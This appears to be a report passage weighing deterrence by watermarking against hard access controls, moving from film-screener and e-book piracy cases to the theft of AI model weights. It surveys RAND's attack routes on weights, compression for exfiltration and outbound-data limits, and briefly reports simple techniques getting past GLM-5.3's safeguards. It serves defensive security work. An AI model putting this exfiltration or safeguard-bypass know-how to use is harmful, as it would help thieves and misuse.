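Films provide a closer test, because the studios knew who had received each copy and could see whether leaks continued. Every year they give members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences preview copies, called screeners, of films that may not yet be on sale. In the 2003–04 awards season, many screeners carried a new digital watermark unique to each tape.

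When seven Oscar-nominated films appeared online, investigators found marks in the files that linked all seven to one Academy member, the actor Carmine Caridi. He admitted sending his tapes to Russell Sprague in Illinois, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man who Distributed Illegally Copied Movies Pleads Guilty* (2004). Sprague had digitised them and made illegal DVDs. The FBI's investigation took about a month and ended an arrangement in which Caridi had supplied Sprague with virtually every screener for at least three years.

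Sprague pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement, which carried up to three years in prison, and the Academy expelled Caridi. A court then ordered Caridi to pay Warner Bros. $300,000, the maximum of $150,000 for each of two films. He had broken a signed agreement with the Academy, according to Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004). With a second suit by Columbia Pictures, damages and legal fees came to more than $600,000, according to Rotten Tomatoes' *Former Academy Member Fined $600K* (2004). By then, Warner Bros. reported, his copy and two recordings made in cinemas had served as masters for pirated discs in more than 21 countries.

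The watermarks showed whose tapes had leaked, but investigators needed Caridi's admission to identify Sprague. Identifying the leaker is harder when the recipient denies involvement. Investigators traced a leaked screener of *The Hateful Eight* to Andrew Kosove, co-head of the film company Alcon Entertainment, who said he had never seen the disc and promised his own investigation (TweakTown's *Dozens of unreleased and recent release movie screeners leak online* quotes his denial).

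Caridi's punishment did not stop the leaks. Andy Baio, a former chief technology officer of Kickstarter, has tracked them for years, and TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* summarises his figures. In the early 2000s, it was common for screeners of every nominated film to leak. In the 2010s about half did, and in 2021 the share fell below 10 per cent for the first time. If fear of the watermark had been the main cause of the decline, the sharpest fall should have come soon after 2004.

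TorrentFreak mainly credits streaming and shorter gaps between a film's cinema and home release. Pirates can copy a film on the day it reaches Netflix, so they have less use for a screener. High-quality copies of all the 2021 nominees were online before the ceremony, and almost none came from screeners. Boing Boing (2012) reports that Baio had already noticed this in 2012, when he wrote that the studios had "won the battle and lost the war". By then 92 per cent of the nominated films were available as copies of ordinary DVDs or Blu-ray discs.

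Other measures changed too. The Academy replaced discs with an online screening room, which combines streaming with watermarks for more than 10,000 members, according to Brightcove's *How the Academy Awards secured films for Oscar® voters* (2025). Police broke up EVO, a group that had leaked many screeners, in late 2022, but such leaks were already rare by then. They have not stopped entirely. TorrentFreak's *Pirates Surprise as Oscar-Nominated Movie Screeners Leak Online Again* (2025) reports that screeners of two Oscar-nominated films, *September 5* and *Nickel Boys*, appeared within minutes of each other in January 2025.

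The threat of being punished after a watermark is traced gives people a reason to be careful, but it works poorly on those who do not realise they are leaking anything. In 2025, the unreleased film *In the Hand of Dante* reached pirate sites with its screener watermark still on it. TorrentFreak's *‘Leaked’ Prerelease Films Were Shared on Vimeo by Industry Insiders* found that an Italian post-production company had left the film publicly accessible on the video site Vimeo for most of a year.

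### France's warnings to file-sharers

A 2009 French law, known as Hadopi after the agency that enforced it, tested the threat of identification nationwide without relying on watermarks. Copyright holders reported illegal sharing on peer-to-peer networks, where users download files from one another, and internet providers had to give the agency the customers' names. The agency sent an email for the first offence and a registered letter for the second. It could refer a third offence within a year to a criminal court, which could suspend the customer's internet account for up to a month.

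Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales were 22 to 25 per cent higher than sales in the other countries predicted. The gain was about 30 per cent for rap and hip hop, which French listeners pirated most, 17 per cent for rock and pop, and 7 per cent for little-pirated music such as classical and jazz. Larger gains in more heavily pirated genres are consistent with former pirates starting to buy music, although the differences between genres were not statistically significant.

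French sales pulled ahead in March 2009, when parliament's debate on the law was in the news. The agency sent its first warning 18 months later and had penalised nobody by the end of the study, so if the law deterred people, announcing it was enough.

Critics doubted that the law caused the rise. TorrentFreak (2012) objected that French sales had climbed faster before March 2009 than after. Danaher and colleagues had tested for an earlier divergence and found no statistically significant difference between France and the other countries until the end of that month. They also conceded that they could not separate the effect of fear of punishment from that of the agency's campaign to promote legal music services, though they thought the timing made the campaign an unlikely cause. The IFPI, the record industry's trade body, had paid Danaher to present the results and write a summary.

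*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) reports a May 2012 survey of 2,000 French internet users that casts more doubt on deterrence. On average, respondents put the chance that the agency would catch someone who downloaded illegally at 36 per cent. In a simple comparison, people whose estimate was 10 percentage points higher were only 1 percentage point less likely to use peer-to-peer networks illegally. But experience of piracy also affects these estimates, because someone who has shared files for years without a warning will think the risk is low. After correcting for this, Arnold and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of perceived risk on illegal use, and concluded that the law had no substantial deterrent effect.

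The corrected result is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The central estimate was a fall of about 5 points, five times the simple estimate, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or about twice as large. Arnold and colleagues do give a good reason to expect little deterrence at first. The first warning carries no penalty, so people can share files until they receive it.

The law also covered only peer-to-peer networks. Arnold and colleagues found that people with many pirates among their friends tended to switch from those networks to download sites and newsgroups that the agency did not monitor. By December 2013 the agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings, but only 54 cases had led to legal action, about one for every 44,000 warnings. Arnold and colleagues attribute the rise in music sales to publicity that taught people about copyright and legal services. The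 sales figures show that something changed in France in 2009, but not how much of the change was due to fear of being identified.

### Few recipients, bound by contract

HarperCollins used watermarks for the narrower purpose of checking its online retailers, whose number was growing as it expanded abroad. In September 2014 the publisher began adding a watermark from the American company Digimarc to its e-books at the time of sale, while keeping ordinary DRM (Groezinger, 2014, *HarperCollins Now Adding Digital Watermark DRM to eBooks*). The system could have identified individual buyers, but HarperCollins wanted it for tracing pirated copies to retailers. If marked books from one retailer turned up on pirate sites, HarperCollins would ask that retailer to improve its security or risk losing the account, Publishers Weekly reported.

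Most of the obstacles to tracing a reader do not apply here. HarperCollins knows its retailers, has a contract with each, and can stop supplying one without going to court. If the retailer is responsible for its own security, HarperCollins does not have to prove which employee or customer was at fault. A retailer that depends on a major publisher's books also has much more to lose than a reader who uploads one of them.

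One leaked book proves little about a retailer, since any customer might have broken the DRM on a legitimate purchase. But if a shop sells 10 per cent of a publisher's e-books and 60 per cent of the marked copies on pirate sites come from it, the publisher has good reason to inspect its security. There appear to be no public figures on whether HarperCollins's retailers leaked less after 2014, so the case for this use of marks rests on the incentives it creates, not on measured results.

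The Caridi case is the best evidence that watermarks can work under such conditions. Studios were willing to sue, and they could match each tape to a person who had signed an agreement and had money and a reputation to lose. Caridi had also been leaking for years, so identifying him cut off his supply of new films.

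## How does a leaked model differ from a pirated film or game?

The film studios could trace Carmine Caridi's screeners because the stolen films appeared in public, and catching him protected the films they sent out the next year. The owner of a stolen model may never see the copy again, and one theft may be enough to cause lasting harm. Most differences between models and films therefore favour hard access controls over attribution. The main exception is that few people have access to a model's weights, which helps both approaches.

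### Who bears the loss

When someone pirates a game, the publisher loses sales and hardly anyone else suffers. A stolen model can harm people who have never dealt with its developer, for example if criminals use it to break into a hospital's computers. The developer pays for security, but much of the benefit goes to other people. IAPS argues that private firms are therefore likely to spend too little on it.

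Suppose a theft would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $2 billion. A security upgrade that lowers the chance of theft by 5 percentage points is worth $10 million to the developer and $110 million to society as a whole. A developer that considers only its own losses will reject the upgrade at any price above $10 million.

Harm to third parties also makes attribution a weaker deterrent. A court could order Caridi to compensate the studios, but few thieves could pay for billions of dollars of damage to strangers. The developer may also prefer to keep a breach quiet, and the police cannot trace a theft they don't know about. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

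### Copies that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall a leaked model or a pirated game. A game's publisher can tolerate copies that circulate after the first twelve weeks, since it has made most of its sales by then, but a dangerous model remains dangerous for as long as someone can run it and its targets remain vulnerable.

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can still correct a mistake after release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order came after Amazon researchers studied a way to get Fable 5 to write exploits, programs that attack a security flaw. F5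 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, reports that Fable 5 returned after 18 days with a retrained filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. A thief who had already copied the weights could have kept using the model during the shutdown and afterwards, without the new filter.

This favours locks, because tracing begins after the developer has lost control. Attribution can still protect the developer's later models.

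### A few data centres

A film studio gives every customer a locked file and a hidden key, so one skilled buyer among millions is enough to defeat the DRM. A developer that offers its model online keeps the weights and any keys on servers that it or a cloud company controls. The risk of a leak therefore depends on how many people and machines can reach the weights, not on how many customers pay to use the model.

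*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, unlike the know-how used to build a model. Frontier weights are therefore less like DVDs than like the military and industrial secrets that Biddle and colleagues left out of their argument.

This is the best reason to expect access controls on weights to outperform DRM. But the attackers may be much stronger than the hobbyists who crack games. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have broken into critical American networks and stayed undetected for months or years. It also notes that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand such attackers.

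Attribution also works better for model weights, because a developer can list everyone who has access to them, vet those people and record what they do, which no studio can do with its audience. The developer's position is similar to that of HarperCollins with its retailers.

### Theft in secret

Film pirates share their copies, which gives investigators a file to examine. A government that steals a model may prefer to run it on its own computers and tell nobody. In the short essay *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee considers it unlikely that a state would publish a stolen American model, because revealing the theft would damage its diplomatic relations. A state would also earn little from selling access, since a company such as OpenAI has more computing power and could charge less. Banerjee thinks a more valuable target would be an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because a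 lagging country could use it privately to catch up.

A weight watermark is useless here because the developer cannot examine the copy. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond recognisably to a secret passphrase, so that its developer can test a suspected copy with it. That works only if the thief lets outsiders query the model. Otherwise the developer has to rely on access records, traces of the break-in or a government's spies.

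Secrecy therefore favours hard access controls, but it also limits the damage, since a model held by one government is less widely available than one on a file-sharing site. The threat of attribution may also help after a theft, because a state that fears exposure has a reason not to publish its copy. Activists who steal a model to release it have no such reason, but the developer can at least check the released copy for a mark.

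### The hardware a thief needs

Any laptop can play a pirated film, but running a large leaked model can take dozens of specialised chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (also called weights), according to F5 Labs. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model fills the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, with no room left for the calculations. Offering such a model to millions of people takes far more chips.

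Those chips are scarce and unevenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. An earlier issue, dated 1 June (Epoch AI, 2026), noted that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. A thief would have to take chips from other work or rent them, and renting can leave payment records that help investigators.

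Hardware therefore limits how many people can use a stolen model, but some kinds of harm require very little computing. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

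Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. An ability that needs a rack of chips today may soon run on a home computer, although the stolen model itself does not shrink. At present, the cost of hardware mainly stops hobbyists, while a state that can break into a guarded data centre can probably also get the chips.

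### A hundred attempts

Since a single leak can be enough, the owner of a model should care about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts to steal a model, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The owner can deter some of the attempts or make each one harder:

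| Measure | Attempts | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| Deterrence halves the attempts | 50 | 1% | 39% |
| Better locks halve the chance of success | 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| Both | 50 | 0.5% | 22% |

Deterrence and locks work equally well here because, when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, the risk depends almost entirely on the number of attempts times the chance of success. Halving either cuts the expected number of leaks from 1 to 0.5.

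If half of the 100 attempts come from a state that ignores the threat of punishment, and deterrence halves the other 50, 75 attempts remain and the chance of a leak is 53 per cent. Even if deterrence stops all the other attackers, the state's 50 attempts leave a 39 per cent chance. Better access controls also work against the state. If they cut each attempt's chance of success to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a leak falls below 10 per cent, even with all 100 attempts.

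But a state is also harder to keep out. If each attempt by the state has a 3 per cent chance of success and each attempt by anyone else has a 1 per cent chance, the overall chance of a leak is 87 per cent. Deterring everyone except the state lowers it to 78 per cent. If access controls halve the other attackers' chances but do not hinder the state, it falls only to 83 per cent. The advantage of access controls over deterrence therefore depends on whether they work against the strongest attacker.

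Real attempts are not independent. If all the attackers depend on the same flaw, most of them will succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives. A developer that notices an attempt can also strengthen its defences. Banerjee points out that an attacker might therefore get only one chance, but would not be surprised if there were many.

### The argument from irreversibility

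The case for putting locks ahead of attribution rests on four premises:

1. A stolen frontier model could seriously harm people other than its owner.
2. Once the weights are out, nobody can reliably recall them or restore the safeguards.
3. Punishment comes after the theft, and the threat of it does not deter some capable attackers.
4. Without the theft, people who would misuse the model could not soon get an equally capable one elsewhere.

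If all four are true, the owner should give priority to preventing the first leak and use attribution as a supplement.

The evidence that a stolen model could do serious harm is clearest for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, both in April 2026. AISI calls the risk from publishing the weights of models with dangerous abilities "persistent and irreversible", and stolen weights that spread online carry the same risk.

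The most doubtful premise is that misusers could not soon find an equally capable model. Open-weight models keep improving, and a thief gains little by stealing what everyone will soon be able to download. Banerjee argues that if open models are only a couple of months behind, other governments have little reason to pay for a stolen one. A less valuable model is also easier to protect by deterrence. The further behind open models are, the less this objection weakens the case for hard access controls.

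### How far open models are behind

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka published the most recent measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, he looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

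Open-weight models are further behind closed models in hacking ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, report that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, but only matched the closed models of half a year earlier.

| Source | Ability measured | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
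| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | About 3 months |

The table does not show a steady trend, partly because the indexes differ. AISI found that the gap in hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed, whereas Epoch AI's general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

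How much a leaked model differs from a pirated film or game depends on the model, as Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 show. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the model never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten tries, so a model well behind the frontier can be dangerous to a weakly defended target. The result is a poor guide to well-protected companies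 because the simulated network had no defenders.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done in April. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues' Firefox exploits independently support the finding about the model's abilities.

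Public test scores may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the whole history with one set of tests, because each test reflects the period when it was written.

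The published gaps also start from a closed model's release date, but a thief might take the model earlier. If someone steals a model three months before its release, and an open model matches it three months after, the thief has a six-month lead.

### What a delay is worth

The open-weight objection implies that a lock only needs to hold until a comparable open model appears. By then, the lock has prevented most of the harm that the theft would have added, even if someone breaks it the next day. In the example of the six-month lead, a lock that delays the theft by five months leaves the thief only one month ahead.

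Delay is most valuable when defenders use the time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived, according to Fasano and colleagues. An early theft could have deprived defenders of that head start. Even Z.ai postponed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

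Finding a vulnerability does not protect anyone until a fix reaches users, and attackers can use the fix to locate the vulnerability, as the Firefox test showed. A delay of a few months may also be too short. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expected the number of new ones to take a long time to level off. A delay achieves little if companies leave their systems unpatched or if nobody can prepare for the danger in time. It achieves almost nothing once an equally capable open model is available, so a developer has little safety reason to guard the weights of a model that open ones have overtaken.

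A short lead can nevertheless have permanent results. A spy agency that uses a stolen model to copy another country's secrets still has them after everyone else has caught up. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. Six months with the model would give a rival state 30 months' worth of research. If access controls had cut its lead to one month, it would have gained only five months' worth. The state would keep that progress even after an open model was released.

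## How can model weights be locked against theft?

A developer can make its weights much harder to steal by keeping few copies, giving few people access, capping how much data can leave the building, and encrypting the weights even while the model runs. Security experts broadly agree on how to stop amateurs and opportunistic hackers, but disagree about whether anything would stop a major state that made the theft a priority. The strictest measures would also slow the developer's own research.

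### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND based its 2024 study on interviews with 32 experts, mostly from governments, security companies and AI developers. It lists 38 routes by which an attacker could get at a model's weights, in nine groups:

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the developer has not updated |
| Misusing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
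| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Using a weakness in its encryption |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software that the developer uses |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up radio signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
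| Supply chain | 3 | Hacking a supplier that has access to the developer's systems |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

The count includes distillation, although that copies a model's abilities, not its weights. RAND accepted a route if it found a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several of them knew of undisclosed cases. Some of the real attacks were surprisingly simple. Hackers reached the payment data of 110 million Target customers through the retailer's heating and ventilation system. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180.

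Strength against one route does nothing against another. A developer with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

The experts also scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Eight routes were infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The experts disagreed most about what states can do, and RAND warns that the scores for states may be too low because the most advanced operations rarely become known.

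### Five attackers and five levels

Each of RAND's five security levels is the protection needed against one of these classes.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights; a log of who opens them; a second check at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers; physical security keys for staff; tests by outside hackers |
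| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies; interfaces that hinder copying; background checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption while the model runs; no phones near the servers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network; armed guards; nobody works on the system alone |

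Each level also requires all the measures of the levels below it. The classes describe the effort behind an attack more than the identity of the attacker. A leading state can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a few SL5-type ones. A developer at SL4 could therefore expect to withstand a state's routine spying, but could still lose its weights if that state made stealing them a high priority.

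RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Independent means that each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through k layers is 0.3ᵏ, which is 9 per cent for two layers, 0.8 per cent for four and less than 0.01 per cent for eight. Real layers are not fully independent when they share an administrator, a supplier or a piece of software, because an attacker who compromises what they share may get through several at once.

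### Fewer copies and fewer people

A model's weights are only as secure as their least protected copy. Researchers like to copy weights to whichever server they are using, and SL2 still allows this within the company's network. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few central places, such as one each for training, research and serving customers. Anyone who wants another full copy needs permission from several people, including a senior executive.

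RAND suggests no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Another 50 or so could work freely with the weights on a network with no outside connections, and about 100 could run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data they could take out. Everyone else would use an interface that returns the model's answers and little more. Some experts insisted that access had to shrink to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

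Even a narrow interface needs careful design. If a program returns a single weight on request, an engineer can run it repeatedly to copy every weight in the model.

### Approval by two people

A developer can require two people to approve any action that could expose the weights. For example, when an engineer submits a change to the code that handles the weights, the system applies it only after a colleague has reviewed it and both have approved. The developer can enforce the rule by splitting a secret key between the two people, so that neither half works alone. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours. Without the delay, a hacker who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose and approve a change overnight.

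The rule protects against a single dishonest employee, and also against an honest one whose account a hacker has stolen. If one employee in a hundred would help a thief, the chance that two picked at random would both help is one in 10,000. But an intelligence service does not pick at random, and may recruit or place both. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one of the two to hold the highest of five grades of staff vetting. Any emergency override defeats the rule, so RAND wants none for code that affects security.

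### Approved software only

A computer with an allowlist runs only approved programs, whereas an ordinary computer runs any program that its antivirus software does not recognise as harmful. The security team tests each program and adds a digital signature, which stops matching if anyone later alters the program. The computer checks the signature before running the program, so a hacker who breaks in cannot simply install a tool for copying the weights.

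Popular machine-learning software depends on so many outside packages that RAND doubts it would pass a strict review. A developer would have to spend heavily on securing that software or write a replacement.

An attacker may also be able to run approved programs in an unexpected order, so that several harmless steps add up to a leak. Thiergart and colleagues report that current AI chips have no defence against this. They suggest making the chip check the order of the steps, or combining many steps into one block that the security team can examine as a whole.

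### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are enormous and its written answers are tiny, so a developer can choose a connection that is fast enough for the answers and far too slow for the weights. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the file ÷ speed of the connection

Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 10 megabits per second takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. If the thief first compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size, sending it takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours.

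| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte | Compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (a fast connection with no real limit) | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 5 per cent of the file per year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 15 months |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example for a research server at SL3) | 285 years | 18 years |

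*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could compress model weights sixteenfold or more, which in simulations cut the time for a theft from months to days. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need a version that works well straight away. A thief can compress further by accepting a version that takes a lot of work to restore.

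They tested this on models hundreds of times smaller than frontier ones. The smallest kept nearly all of its score on a general knowledge test at sixteenfold compression. A larger one lost much more at milder compression, though the researchers also did less to restore its performance. Other measurements suggested that big models may compress better than small ones, but nobody has shown that a frontier model would still work well after this process. RAND had already advised developers to assume that a thief needs to take only a tenth of the file's size, and preferably to assume even less. Sixteenfold compression would reduce the file to about 6% of its size. RAND's example for an isolated SL5 network allows 50 gigabytes to leave each month, so a terabyte model compressed to 62.5 gigabytes could get out in under six weeks if the people who approve each transfer missed it.

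Slowing a thief down is useful mainly because it gives the developer time to notice. Brown and colleagues express the chance that a theft finishes undetected as

(1 − d)ᵀ

where d is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days the theft takes. Suppose d is 1 per cent. A thief who needs 14 hours will almost certainly finish, while one who needs 15 months has about a 1 per cent chance. If the thief is careful enough to cut d to 0.1 per cent, which is the figure Brown and colleagues use, the chance over 15 months rises to 63 per cent. A tight limit with poor monitoring is therefore a weak defence.

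The limit on data transfer speed should be in the hardware, for example in a cable that cannot carry data any faster, because a hacker who controls the software can switch off a software limit. A hardware limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so SL4 includes blocked USB ports and a ban on phones and laptops near the servers.

The experts who advised RAND disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, others useless and very damaging to legitimate work. A rough calculation shows why both views are possible. Five per cent of a terabyte per year is about 137 megabytes a day. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical customer receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes, so a server under this limit could serve about 4,600 people. That may be plenty for a company's own researchers but is far too few for a product with 100 million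 users. Compressing the answers or adding servers would help, although each new server also gives a thief another route for getting the weights out. Half an hour of video a day per user would take tens of thousands of times as much data as the text.

Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on its own servers and creating images, sound and video elsewhere, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the weights. They also tested two changes to the weights themselves:

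- Training a model so that its weights are harder to compress made compression only 3 to 10 per cent more costly.
- Rearranging the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces stolen on different days. But a thief can undo much of the rearrangement with some extra computing.

They are more hopeful about forensic watermarks, which help trace a theft but do not prevent it. A server that only answers questions should be easier to monitor than an ordinary network because it behaves predictably. But its workload varies so much that a careful thief could hide the theft within normal changes in activity.

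### Encryption while the model runs

Developers routinely encrypt weights in storage and when sending them between machines. But a chip needs the actual numbers for its calculations, so the weights normally sit unencrypted in its memory while the model runs. Anyone who controls the computer can then read them.

Confidential computing protects weights while the model runs by giving the chip a sealed area that the rest of the computer cannot read. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside that area, with a key that never leaves it. Approved code runs the model there and returns the answer. A hacker who has taken over the computer's operating system sees only encrypted data going in and answers coming out.

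The developer still has to know that it is sending its weights to a genuine chip and not to a program that imitates one. Attestation provides the proof in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. It signs the fingerprint with its secret key and sends it to the server that holds the encrypted weights.
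4. The server checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software, and sends the weights only if both are right.

If someone alters the software, its fingerprint changes and the server denies access. Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code has flaws.

Unlike a seller of films or games, an AI developer that runs its model in its own data centre keeps the device that holds the key, so few people get the chance to take the device apart. Those who do include maintenance staff and, where the developer rents its computers, the cloud company's employees.

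Current chips do not protect well against such people. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but the version for AI chips was not ready for everyday use. As of March 2026, according to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relied on the computer's main processor to seal off their memory and check their code, and commercial security guarantees did not cover physical attacks.

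### Hardware that never releases the weights

A hardware security module is a sealed device that stores a secret key and uses it on request without revealing it. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites need this kind of protection for their keys. RAND proposes a similar device for AI models. It would accept questions, return answers and allow some further training, but it would have no command for reading out the weights. Even the developer's entire staff working together could not extract them through the device's normal functions, and a tamper-proof case would protect against drills and probes.

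A secret key is a short string of digits that fits on one small chip, whereas a frontier model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange data. In 2024, RAND knew of no working device that locks model weights in hardware the way a chip can lock a key. Engineers would have to decide how to copy the weights into new devices when demand rises and how to keep the devices synchronized during training. They would also have to stop an attacker from working out the weights from a long series of the model's answers.

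For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do next. The respondents ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. This suggests that even people who work on locking weights do not expect locks to be enough. Three of the authors work for a company that sells security testing and audits, so they have more to gain from the proposals on audits than from those on hardware.

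### A standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it aims to make American developers able to adopt SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It does not ask developers to adopt SL5 now.

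Some of the preparation takes years, so the first draft of the standard, published in March 2026, covers only the slow parts, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It contains 43 controls and aims for 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues designed it to withstand an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They intend it mainly for a developer whose models can nearly do AI research by themselves and so may be worth more inside the company than as products.

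The standard places one closed network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet and can link several sites. Inside it are the weight enclaves, the only places where unencrypted weights may exist. Each enclave:

- occupies a single site and has a physical cap on outgoing data;
- runs only signed code, so researchers cannot type in commands and see what happens;
- sends anything larger than the cap on encrypted disks, which staff carry out under guard.

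AI models can write and run experiments with fewer restrictions in the outer network, away from the weights. Staff enter the secure areas through double doors that admit one person at a time, and at least two fully vetted people must be present. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Metal shielding surrounds the racks because a spy can recover information from the faint radio signals computers give off.

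This network is closed to the public, so customers could not use a model on it. A developer could protect an unreleased research model this way but would need other arrangements for a model it sells online.

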